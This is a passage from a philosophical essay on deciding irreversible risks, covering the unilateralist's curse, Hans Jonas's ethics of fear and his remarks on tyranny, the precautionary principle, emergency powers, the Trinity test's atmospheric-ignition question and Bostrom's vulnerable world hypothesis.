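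An actor who cannot consult anyone can still allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic. Sensible bidders similarly bid less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious actors should be if the true values of possible steps also follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should act on any estimate above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four.

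If four actors each use the higher threshold instead of acting on any positive estimate, the chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The chance that none of them takes a step worth +1 rises from almost zero to about 6 percent.

People may find this adjustment difficult. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) gives average bids from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. Participants bid 3.78 in a design where fully rational bidders would have bid about 3. In another design, where bidders would bid about 2 whether they were fully rational or ignored the winner's curse, participants bid 2.03. This suggests that they could work out a sensible bid but did not allow for what they would learn by winning.

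The third remedy is to keep one's own opinion but defer to others on what to do, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting only the tallest actor decide would reduce the risk in the five-actor example from 58 to 16 percent, because only one actor's error would matter. Bostrom and colleagues suggest more plausible rules, such as obeying existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote among those able to act. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work before Asilomar followed a version of this approach by waiting for a joint decision.

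National laws are not enough when several countries could act, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the step. If the actors cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and go ahead only if most of the others would approve. This works well if they can predict one another's views. The method helps less when actors overestimate how many others agree with them, but some of them will still realize that they are unusually optimistic and hold back.

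### Those able to act and those affected

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should take part in such a vote. The actors able to take the step are often easy to identify, but two out of three of them might favour it while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. The all-affected principle would give those millions a vote.

Leaving out people who cannot act may also make the vote less accurate. Suppose ten countries consider a technology. Seven decide it is too dangerous to develop, and three build it. If only those three can vote on using it, they may approve it unanimously even though most of the ten were opposed.

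But outsiders may lack the information they need. The public can't judge whether scientists should publish a dangerous discovery without learning what it is. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suggest that the scientists imagine how a majority would vote if it knew about the discovery. This may improve the scientists' decision, but hypothetical consent does not authorize it.

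It is also unclear whether an actor who will ignore the result should have a vote. If four countries agree to follow a decision and a fifth does not, letting the fifth vote seems unfair, because only the other four have given up their freedom to act. Excluding the fifth might encourage it to cooperate, but would not stop it from going ahead.

### Austin's rabbits and Ellsberg's leak

Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria, imported rabbits from England in 1859 for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". According to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, 24 of them arrived on Christmas Day and multiplied into thousands within three years. Rabbits spread across the continent within 50 years.

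Australians have never managed to reverse this. They built an estimated 320,000 kilometres of rabbit-proof fence, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*. The best-known fence, in Western Australia, was finished after rabbits had already entered the state. In 1950 scientists released myxomatosis, a disease that killed rabbits very quickly, but the rabbits began to develop resistance. They still cost the Australian economy more than 200 million dollars a year.

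Bostrom and colleagues use Austin as an example of the curse because many other people could have introduced wild rabbits. But he did not defy a cautious majority, since others had already released rabbits. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, found more than 90 earlier records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits, and concluded that releases were frequent and widespread.

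Peacock and Abbott blame quolls, which are native predators, for the failure of most early releases, and think that rabbits later became established from several places. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) instead traces the invasion to Austin's rabbits. Austin's rabbits may have survived better because some were wild, while many of the earlier ones were tame and floppy-eared like domestic breeds. On either account, landowners had seen many releases fail, so a vote among them in 1859 would probably have let Austin go ahead. His case is good evidence that one person can cause irreversible harm, but weaker evidence that a vote would prevent it.

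In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, acting alone, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War that revealed how hopeless the American military position was. Many people admire the outcome, but most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among the people able to leak them, he would have had to keep quiet.

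Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. But the public could not have voted on whether to publish the documents without knowing what was in them. A reader commenting on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that the model does not fit Ellsberg's case, because most of those who kept the papers secret had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed, and so were not just making honest estimates of the common good. Bostrom and colleagues also warn, in the 2013 version of their paper, that conformity can help groups that are already powerful. A criminal cartel, for instance, may be more stable if each boss defers to the others.

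Other cases are harder to judge. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which helped start Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded he had overestimated the German threat, but he could not take back what he had told them.

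### Whether acting alone has done more good than harm

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that history would have gone better if everyone had conformed, because people who defied their contemporaries began much of what we now consider progress. In the 2013 version, they admit that their principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun.

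Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of such dissenters better than the failures. Or people may once have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. If they are still too deferential, removing the curse alone could make decisions worse. Bostrom and colleagues think excessive deference is less likely in modern science, which rewards originality.

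In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that pressure to conform is still strong. Dissenters can lose funding, promotions and friends, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. He thinks acting alone does far more good than harm in most fields. He says people already understand the dangers in fields such as weapons technology, where altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a project should argue about its specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule.

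Hornbein's examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. But a list of people who were right is no basis for judging how often acting alone turns out well. Both cases also differ from releasing a self-spreading organism, because Semmelweis could have abandoned handwashing if more patients had died, and Petrov helped to prevent an irreversible step.

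Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why acting alone is often harmless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing even if a computer predicts side effects, because the later stages of testing exist to find them. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people consider worthless, since a market economy depends on the few that succeed.

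This works because people can abandon the failures. Suppose nine of ten ventures fail at a cost of 1 each and the tenth brings a gain of 100. The net gain is 91. If nobody could end the failures and each eventually cost 20, there would be a net loss of 80.

Armstrong therefore thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has not already built in protection. For example, researchers who altered flu viruses relied on ordinary safety reviews, which nobody had designed for a small chance of catastrophe. This argument answers Hornbein well for irreversible technologies, because institutions have little experience with them and may be unable to correct a mistake.

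### Whether rational actors escape the curse

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that actors who simply follow their own estimates are not fully rational. It applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning about jurors to scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Suppose there are fifteen scientists, each of whom judges correctly 75 percent of the time, and the paper is as likely to be good as bad.

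A scientist who favours publication makes a difference only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are all following their own judgment, their silence means they all think the paper is harmful, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, silence is no longer evidence of what anyone thinks, and she should return to her own judgment. In the essay's stable solution, each scientist who favours publication goes ahead only about 15 percent of the time.

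At that rate, someone in a group of fully rational actors publishes a harmful paper about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone follows their own judgment. A good paper goes unpublished about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in either direction less than 2 percent of the time. According to the essay, the chance of a harmful publication in a very large group can approach either zero or one, depending on how accurate the actors are and how cautious they need to be.

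The essay also cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms in federal auctions bid impressively rationally, unlike the participants in Holt and Sherman's experiment. Firms that bid often can learn from their losses. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous organism may face the choice only once, so it would be risky to rely on them having similar skill.

### Shared errors and private interests

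The model assumes that actors make independent errors. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organizations trying to protect AI systems that may deserve moral concern, each of which judges a proposal correctly 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will mistake a harmful proposal for a good one. If they all rely on the same report, the chance is 10 percent, because they are all right or wrong together.

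Shared errors also weaken the case for voting. In the example with five actors and a step worth −1, harm occurs 58 percent of the time if anyone can act alone and 3 percent of the time under majority vote. If half the variance in each actor's error comes from a source they all share, the figures are about 41 and 11 percent. If they share the whole error, both figures are 16 percent, so voting makes no difference. Austin's case may have been close to this, since his neighbours probably shared his view of rabbits.

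The model also leaves out self-interest. If each of the five expects a private benefit of 1 from a step worth −1 to everyone, each has a 50 percent chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one will rises to 97 percent. A law with penalties might solve this problem, but sharing evidence or adjusting estimates would not, because an actor can know that a step is harmful and still profit from it.

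Even where its assumptions hold, the model is about making correct decisions, so it supports conclusions about legitimacy only indirectly. One connection comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite. Raz held that the usual way to justify someone's authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have if they follow it than if they rely on their own judgment. If five governments all want to serve the common good and would make fewer mistakes by following a joint procedure, each has a reason to accept the procedure's authority.

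But this argument does not show that the procedure must be democratic. A panel of experts might make fewer mistakes than a public vote, and even letting the tallest person decide would be better than letting everyone act alone. By this reasoning, people affected by the decision would get a vote only if including them improved the decision.

The case for giving them a vote anyway has to rest on their right to a say. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a paper about AI systems that act without involving others, argues that concerns about legitimacy can rule out a unilateral solution even if its designers predict the results correctly. On this view, a government that released the mosquito alone and ended malaria could still have wronged the neighbours it never consulted. The unilateralist's curse can't explain their complaint, because the government was right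 about the mosquito.

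## Hans Jonas, fear and the case for rule by guardians

If avoiding an irreversible mistake matters more than anything else, it can seem sensible to put careful, well-informed people in charge and stop consulting everyone else. The philosopher Hans Jonas considered this idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He knew what dictatorship was like. *La sabiduría del temor* (Coronel Tarancón, 2023) recounts that Jonas, a German Jew, went into exile under the Nazis, fought them in the British army, and returned to find that they had murdered his mother at Auschwitz.

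### From the reach of technology to the priority of bad news

Jonas began with how technology has changed what people can do. Older moral philosophy dealt mainly with acts whose effects were nearby and easy to foresee, such as breaking a promise or injuring a neighbour. Modern technology has effects across the world and over centuries, and many of them build up from small decisions that seem harmless. People's power to cause such effects has outgrown their ability to predict them. Jonas had already argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that ethics therefore needs a new foundation.

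Jonas worried less about nuclear war than about gradual damage from rising production, consumption and population. He thought people's dread of nuclear war would help them avoid it. They feel no such dread about the slow exhaustion of the planet, because most of its victims will be strangers who live after them.

Jonas then set a rule that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity or with its "essence", which includes people's ability to govern their own lives. He allowed that a person may risk her own life, and sometimes even end it, but he held that humanity has no right to end itself and that nobody can assume future people would agree to it.

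Jonas tried to derive this rule from biology. He argued that purposes exist in nature because every living thing acts to keep itself alive, and he took it as self-evident that having purposes is better than having none. Many philosophers deny that facts about what organisms do can show what people ought to do. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote in which Jonas admitted that his starting point "exploits a spontaneous preference". The rule may not need this support, since people who reject the argument from biology can still refuse to gamble with human survival.

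Jonas concluded that people should give the worse forecast priority when everything is at stake and forecasts are unreliable. Under this rule, if one group of scientists expects a technology to make everyone rich and another expects it to end human life, people should act on the second forecast, even if they think the first is more likely to be right.

Forecasts of bad outcomes can also help people discover what they value, a method Jonas called the "heuristics of fear". Someone may be unable to say what makes a human life worth living, yet recoil from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers breed people for their jobs and keep them content with drugs. From that reaction, she can learn that she values freedom more than contentment. Jonas thought people have a duty to imagine such losses, and a second duty to let themselves be frightened by them.

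Jonas also defended alarmists whose predicted disasters never arrive, since their warnings may have prevented them. Some warnings do prevent disasters, but errors are hard to detect because a false alarm and a successful warning both end with no disaster. A government that imposed sacrifices out of fear could therefore always claim that they had worked.

### Whether anyone can have a duty to be afraid

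Jonas told people to summon up fear of the danger to later generations. But people can't usually feel an emotion on command, and philosophers commonly hold that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, distinguishes three things people ordinarily mean when they tell someone she ought to be afraid: that the danger is real, that fear would help her deal with it, or that a good person would feel it. Jonas also made all three of these claims about the danger to later generations.

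Ferguson interprets this demand using Aristotle, who thought that fear comes from imagining a future harm and that imagination is partly under our control. A driver who once narrowly avoided a crash can deliberately picture it whenever she approaches the same junction. She may not feel afraid, but picturing it makes her careful. On this reading, Jonas asked people to imagine future harms, which they can choose to do, and hoped that fear would follow.

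This rescues the duty but makes fear less important. If the driver slows down without feeling anything, she has done all that other road users could ask of her. Ferguson similarly objects that people may be able to take later generations seriously through reasoning alone. He also asks how much fear Jonas could demand of children, or of people with little power to change anything, and notes that fear can paralyse people or drive them into denial. The evidence is mixed. Coronel Tarancón cites research suggesting that apocalyptic messages about climate change discourage action, and other research that found no evidence that hopeful messages work well.

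It is also unclear which harm to imagine. A parliament deciding whether to release a self-spreading mosquito could picture a ruined fishery or a child dying of malaria. Both are frightening, but they support opposite decisions.

### What Jonas said about tyranny

Elected governments answer to living voters, and Jonas doubted that people in rich countries would willingly give up comforts for people not yet born. He therefore asked whether another kind of government would be better at imposing sacrifice, and he took the Marxist alternative most seriously. Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* lists the advantages he saw in theory: an economy planned around needs instead of profit, rulers with total power, and a morality of self-denial. But he also thought that Marxist governments had in practice been just as devoted to technology and economic gain as their rivals, and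 he used his last chapter to attack their dream of a future paradise.

The passages that have troubled readers most are about what a desperate situation might require. According to Dinneen, Jonas wrote of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He also wondered whether its leaders would have to use a version of Plato's "noble lie", a myth that rulers tell citizens for the good of the state. Leaders might, for instance, promise a utopia they did not believe in to get people to accept austerity.

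Jonas wanted people to change their way of life "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and he called it the better hope that the "grim truth" might inspire the many as well as the few. But in a 1985 lecture in Bonn, quoted by Ferguson, he still accepted "a temporary absence of freedom" if physical survival required it. In his memoirs he again insisted that survival would require some limits on freedom, and complained that the philosopher Karl Popper had publicly accused him of supporting authoritarian government.

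Richard Wolin, a historian of ideas whom Ferguson quotes, thinks Jonas flirted with "educational dictatorship" because he did not trust ordinary citizens to want what is good. Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017) gives a milder reading, in which Jonas opposed openly authoritarian regimes but would have accepted rule by benevolent technocrats as a lesser evil.

Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as applications of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas described a future tyranny for the same reason that Huxley described a drugged society, to frighten people into changing course while they still had a choice. This fits Jonas's preference for voluntary change and explains why he dwelt on a prospect he disliked. But the threat works only if tyranny would be justified once voluntary change had failed, and his remarks in the lecture and memoirs do not seem intended to scare an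 audience. He seems to have endorsed tyranny conditionally, as a temporary last resort.

Even this limited endorsement fits badly with Jonas's own principles. A tyranny might be well informed, but it might also be ignorant, cruel and permanent, and his rule of giving priority to the worse forecast means people should expect the latter. He also forbade gambling with humanity's essence, and a permanent tyranny would destroy people's ability to govern their own lives. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, makes a related objection to the noble lie: responsibility has to come from freedom, so rulers cannot produce it by forcing or deceiving people.

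### Weak and strong precaution

Many people regard Jonas as the philosopher behind the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The weak form lets governments act on incomplete evidence and consider the cost, but does not require them to act. Strong forms require regulators to block an activity that might cause serious harm unless its supporters can show that it is safe, even if blocking it is expensive.

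Jonas's rule is stricter than the weak form. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that the legal principle provides for provisional measures, which governments adjust as the science improves, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away and treated precaution as an absolute duty. But his rule is narrower than the strong form, because it covers only threats to humanity as a whole.

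Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Suppose a company wants to sell a genetically modified crop that resists drought. Under the principle, regulators must block the crop because it might damage wild plants, but they must also allow it because blocking it might leave people hungry in a dry year. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, such as a new organism, and overlook others, such as the hunger it might have prevented. If he is right, fear is a poor guide to which precautions to take.

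This objection has less force against the weak form, which lets people compare dangers. It applies to Jonas's rule only when both options threaten human survival. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids might prevent one extinction but cause another if someone used it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. A rule that always favours the worst forecast gives people no way to choose between these options, so they would have to ask which extinction was more likely.

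In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle that avoids the contradiction. He adapted it from Rawls, who had described when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Gardiner would choose that option only if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, the other options could end in a disaster they cannot accept, and they care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. The disaster must also be a realistic possibility, so that people cannot block a project by imagining far-fetched ones.

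Suppose a town's present water treatment will bring benefits worth between 90 and 100, and a new treatment could bring 110 or poison everyone, with unknown probabilities. The town gives up at most 20 by keeping the old treatment, so Gardiner's principle recommends keeping it. If the old water were already killing hundreds of people a year, keeping it would do serious harm and the principle would not apply. The principle also doesn't settle whether to release the mosquitoes, because malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year and refusing a way to suppress it could allow many of those deaths to continue.

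Gardiner's version is easier to defend than the strong form, but experts cannot apply it alone, just as ecologists could not decide for the villagers whether a replanted hillside made up for the old one. People who would bear different losses will disagree about which losses are small enough to accept, and someone must have the right to decide.

### Whether guardians would be cautious

Guardianship is rule by people who supposedly know better than the public and whom the public cannot control. Plato compared the state to a ship, whose crew should leave the steering to someone who has studied navigation. The argument looks strongest for dangerous technologies. Voters have little reason to spend months studying a risk when each has only one vote, and politicians seldom stay in office long enough to see the results of their decisions.

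Most societies rely on experts to license drugs and inspect reactors, but these experts are not guardians, because an elected legislature can change the laws they work under. Robert Dahl argued in 1985 that American decisions about nuclear weapons had in effect passed to real guardians, because neither voters nor most of their representatives had any control over those decisions. He objected that such decisions depend on moral judgments as well as technical ones, and that weapons experts are no better than other people at making the moral ones.

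The need for caution does not show that guardians would be cautious. Rulers who do not answer to voters still have rivals, ambitions and favourite projects. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted the rivers feeding the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, although they expected the sea to shrink, and most of it is now gone. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which officials blamed on contaminated meat.

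People also could not remove guardians who turned out to be reckless. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe each year is 1 percent under a careful tyrant, 20 percent under a reckless one and 2 percent under elected governments. Over 30 years, the risk is about 26 percent under the careful tyrant, nearly 100 percent under the reckless one and 45 percent under elected governments. A tyrant of unknown character is therefore safer than elections only if the chance of getting a careful one is above about 74 percent, so the argument depends heavily on choosing well the first time. Jonas wanted the loss of freedom to be temporary, which would reduce this danger if someone could force the tyrant to leave.

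Guardians may also fear the wrong thing. China's one-child policy, introduced nationally in 1980, is close to what Jonas had in mind. Rulers who had consulted scientists imposed a planned sacrifice for the sake of later generations. Song Jian, a missile scientist, had projected that China would have more than four billion people within about a century if women kept having three children each. But the average had already fallen from nearly six to below three during the 1970s. Officials enforced the policy with forced abortions and sterilizations. The government now encourages larger families, because the population is ageing and has begun to shrink.

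A free press makes bad news harder to hide, though it does not guarantee that rulers will fear the right things. Soviet engineers learned in 1983 that the shutdown system in one type of reactor could briefly increase its power, yet nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl, where a reactor of that type exploded three years later. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because its rulers hear about shortages and expect voters to punish them.

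Autocracies have sometimes done better than democracies. China cut its fine-particle air pollution by about 40 percent between 2013 and 2021, faster than most democracies have managed. Elected governments have also been slow to cut greenhouse gas emissions, as Jonas would have expected. But they can make sacrifices for the future when the sacrifices are modest. In 1987 many of them, along with several autocracies, agreed to limit chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, before scientists had settled every question about the damage.

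These examples are weak evidence about forms of government. Rich countries are more likely to be democracies and can more easily afford precautions, and autocracies use censorship to hide many of their failures. No government of either kind has dealt with a technology that clearly threatened human survival, so there is little evidence of how guardians would handle the case that worried Jonas most.

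The history of thalidomide, a sedative that injured about 10,000 unborn children, suggests that the type of regime may matter less than the quality of its regulators. West Germany, a democracy, let a company sell the drug without a prescription from 1957. East Germany, a dictatorship, refused to license it. The United States also refused, and Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, resisted pressure from the manufacturer for more than a year. Kelsey was as cautious as any guardian could have been, but she worked for an agency that Congress could reform or abolish, and in 1962 Congress gave it more power.

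## Emergency powers and acting without a mandate

Jonas would have accepted a temporary loss of freedom if survival required it, and rulers have made similar claims in wars and disasters since ancient times. Kalyvas, in *Dictatorship*, identifies the principle behind such claims as the maxim that necessity knows no law. For a dangerous technology, the argument has four premises:

1. Something threatens to destroy a society, or humanity as a whole.
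2. It will probably strike before the usual procedure can produce a decision.
3. Someone has a means of preventing it.
4. If following a procedure would destroy the people it exists to protect, someone may set it aside.

The conclusion is that whoever has the means may use it without a mandate.

The first three premises are factual claims, often made by the person who wants to act. The second also depends on how risky the remedy is. Suppose a vote takes six months and an untested remedy has a 10 percent chance of being as disastrous as the threat, but six months of study would find and fix the flaw. If the threat has a 1 percent chance of striking each month, waiting carries a risk of about 6 percent and is safer than acting now. If the monthly chance is 3 percent, the risk of waiting is about 17 percent and acting now is safer.

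### Supreme emergency and the Roman dictators

The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended a narrow version of the fourth premise in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and applied it to Britain's bombing of German cities. Walzer held that deliberately killing civilians is wrong, but a government may do it if the danger is imminent, defeat would be a catastrophe far worse than an ordinary lost war, and nothing else will work. He thought Britain met these conditions when it stood nearly alone against the Nazis, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, when most of the German civilian deaths from the raids occurred.

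Walzer also thought that leaders who kill innocent people in a supreme emergency still do wrong and must bear the guilt. On this view, an emergency can excuse an act without giving anyone the right to do it.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in *Political Theology* (1922) that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning whoever can declare that the normal rules no longer apply and choose what to do instead. No constitution can list every emergency in advance, so Schmitt thought someone must hold this power whatever the law says. He later joined the Nazi party, which had suspended civil liberties in February 1933 through an emergency decree that stayed in force until 1945.

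*States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* rejects Schmitt's picture because even under the strongest emergency powers, other institutions still limit what one person can do, so the state is never wholly subject to that person's will. Schmitt's claim also describes power more than legitimacy. A general who can ignore the courts may decide in practice when the rules apply without having the right to do so.

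In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino describe a more restrained model from the Roman Republic. The Senate would declare an emergency and ask the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. The dictator could suspend ordinary rights, but he did not decide whether there was an emergency, could not change the constitution, and served for at most six months. His task was to restore the normal order. The system failed when Sulla and then Julius Caesar held the office without the six-month limit.

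Modern writers have tried to build similar limits into law. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, notes that emergency powers are usually justified by an imminent threat to the state's existence. He thinks terrorist attacks fall short of this but can cause panic, and he would let governments take short-term measures to contain the panic. A simple majority of the legislature could continue the emergency at first, but later renewals would need 60 percent, then 70, then 80.

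An irreversible act undermines the justification for the Roman model of temporary dictatorship. A dictator who loses a battle cannot bring back the dead, but when his term ends, the consuls can still make peace or keep fighting. If he releases a self-spreading mosquito on his last day, the consuls regain their full authority but can no longer decide whether it should spread.

A defender of emergency action can reply that some irreversible acts are necessary if any constitution is to survive to be restored. If an asteroid were about to hit Earth, nobody would object to deflecting it because the deflection was permanent. This reply is good when the threat is nearly certain and the remedy is much less dangerous, but weaker when the remedy itself might destroy everything.

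### The Trinity test

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) calls the Trinity test, held in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the scientific apex of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. Three years earlier, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the fear that such a bomb would set off a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*). The fear was that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy, which would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned.

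J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the trip to July 1943, but it probably took place soon after the 1942 Berkeley meeting. Compton later recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind" (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

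The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that it turned out to be slightly less. The anecdote was published fourteen years after the test, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied there had been any such chance. If the figure was real, it meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, not counting anyone born later. Physicists could estimate the probability, but they could not use physics to decide whether three in a million was low enough.

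The most detailed document available is LA-602, a report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Some popular accounts wrongly place it before the test. Teller and Konopinski apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which remains unpublished.

LA-602 compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that nuclei would react whenever they came into contact at high enough energy. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand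 tonnes of nuclear explosive, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The report's final page still allows for a "distant" chance that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and calls for further work because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no nuclear explosion could make the air or oceans burn in this way.

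LA-602 also cannot show how confident anyone was in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke think that scientists could not then rule out ignition, but Bethe recalled in 1991 that Konopinski's work had settled the question. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations. He was arguing, however, that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to make the first test look riskier.

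A calculation can also contain errors that the people who made it do not suspect. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and a 1 percent chance of ignition given such an error, that possibility alone would add ten in a million to the risk, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tonnes because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert, and radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands.

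### Who approved the risk

The scientists at Berkeley knew of the danger that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, as did Compton and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves later recalled being annoyed when Fermi, apparently joking, offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, a civilian who helped oversee the project for the government, also knew. He wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. There is no sign that anyone asked the president to accept the risk. Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that the scientists raised the danger with civilian leaders, but that claim is too broad because Conant knew of it.

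President Roosevelt had approved the building of a bomb, and President Truman let the work continue after he learned the details in April 1945. Congress had funded the work, though only a few members knew what the money was for. Groves and Oppenheimer chose the hour of the test after waiting for a storm to pass. They therefore had authorization to develop a weapon, but no mandate to risk igniting the atmosphere. People in neutral countries such as Sweden had not authorized any of it.

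The emergency argument does not fill this gap. Compton had weighed the risk against Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test. The war with Japan was still killing many people, but Japan could no longer threaten the existence of the United States. Rotblat had helped start the British project because he feared a German bomb, and he left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Much of the remaining hurry was diplomatic, since Truman wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened the day after the test.

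The scientists also had more time than it seems, because they had known of the question for three years. They could not have held a public debate without revealing the bomb, but they could have consulted more widely in secret. Britain and the United States had agreed in 1943 that neither would use the bomb without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945. The two governments could have asked a panel of outside physicists to check the calculations and then decided together whether to accept any remaining risk. Most of humanity would still have had no say, but the decision would not have been left to the people who most wanted to see whether the bomb worked.

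### Permanent powers against dangerous inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines a threat that would make emergency government permanent. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually draw a black ball, and that it will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance are much stronger than they are now.

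Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical world of "easy nukes", where physics allows anyone to make a nuclear weapon from household materials instead of scarce uranium or plutonium. If only one person in a million tried to use such a weapon each year, a world of 8 billion people would face 8,000 attempts. Punishing the culprits afterwards would help little, so governments would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance.

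Bostrom describes a surveillance system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones when they saw something suspicious. He argues that in some cases the system would have to be in place before the dangerous technology was invented. He presents the vulnerable world hypothesis as a reason to consider such powers, and acknowledges that they could produce tyranny. They also lack the main safeguard of the Roman model, a limited term. A dictator's term can end when the enemy withdraws, but once people know how to build a nuclear weapon easily, that knowledge remains. If surveillance must start before the weapon is invented, no event marks the beginning of the emergency either.

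In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will cause great harm. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergencies to strengthen their own authority and hide what they are doing. Their examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely. The threat of nuclear war similarly led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its missiles. Cremer and Kemp expect the reflex to be stronger when officials claim to be preventing human extinction, since the harm from almost any measure looks small by comparison.

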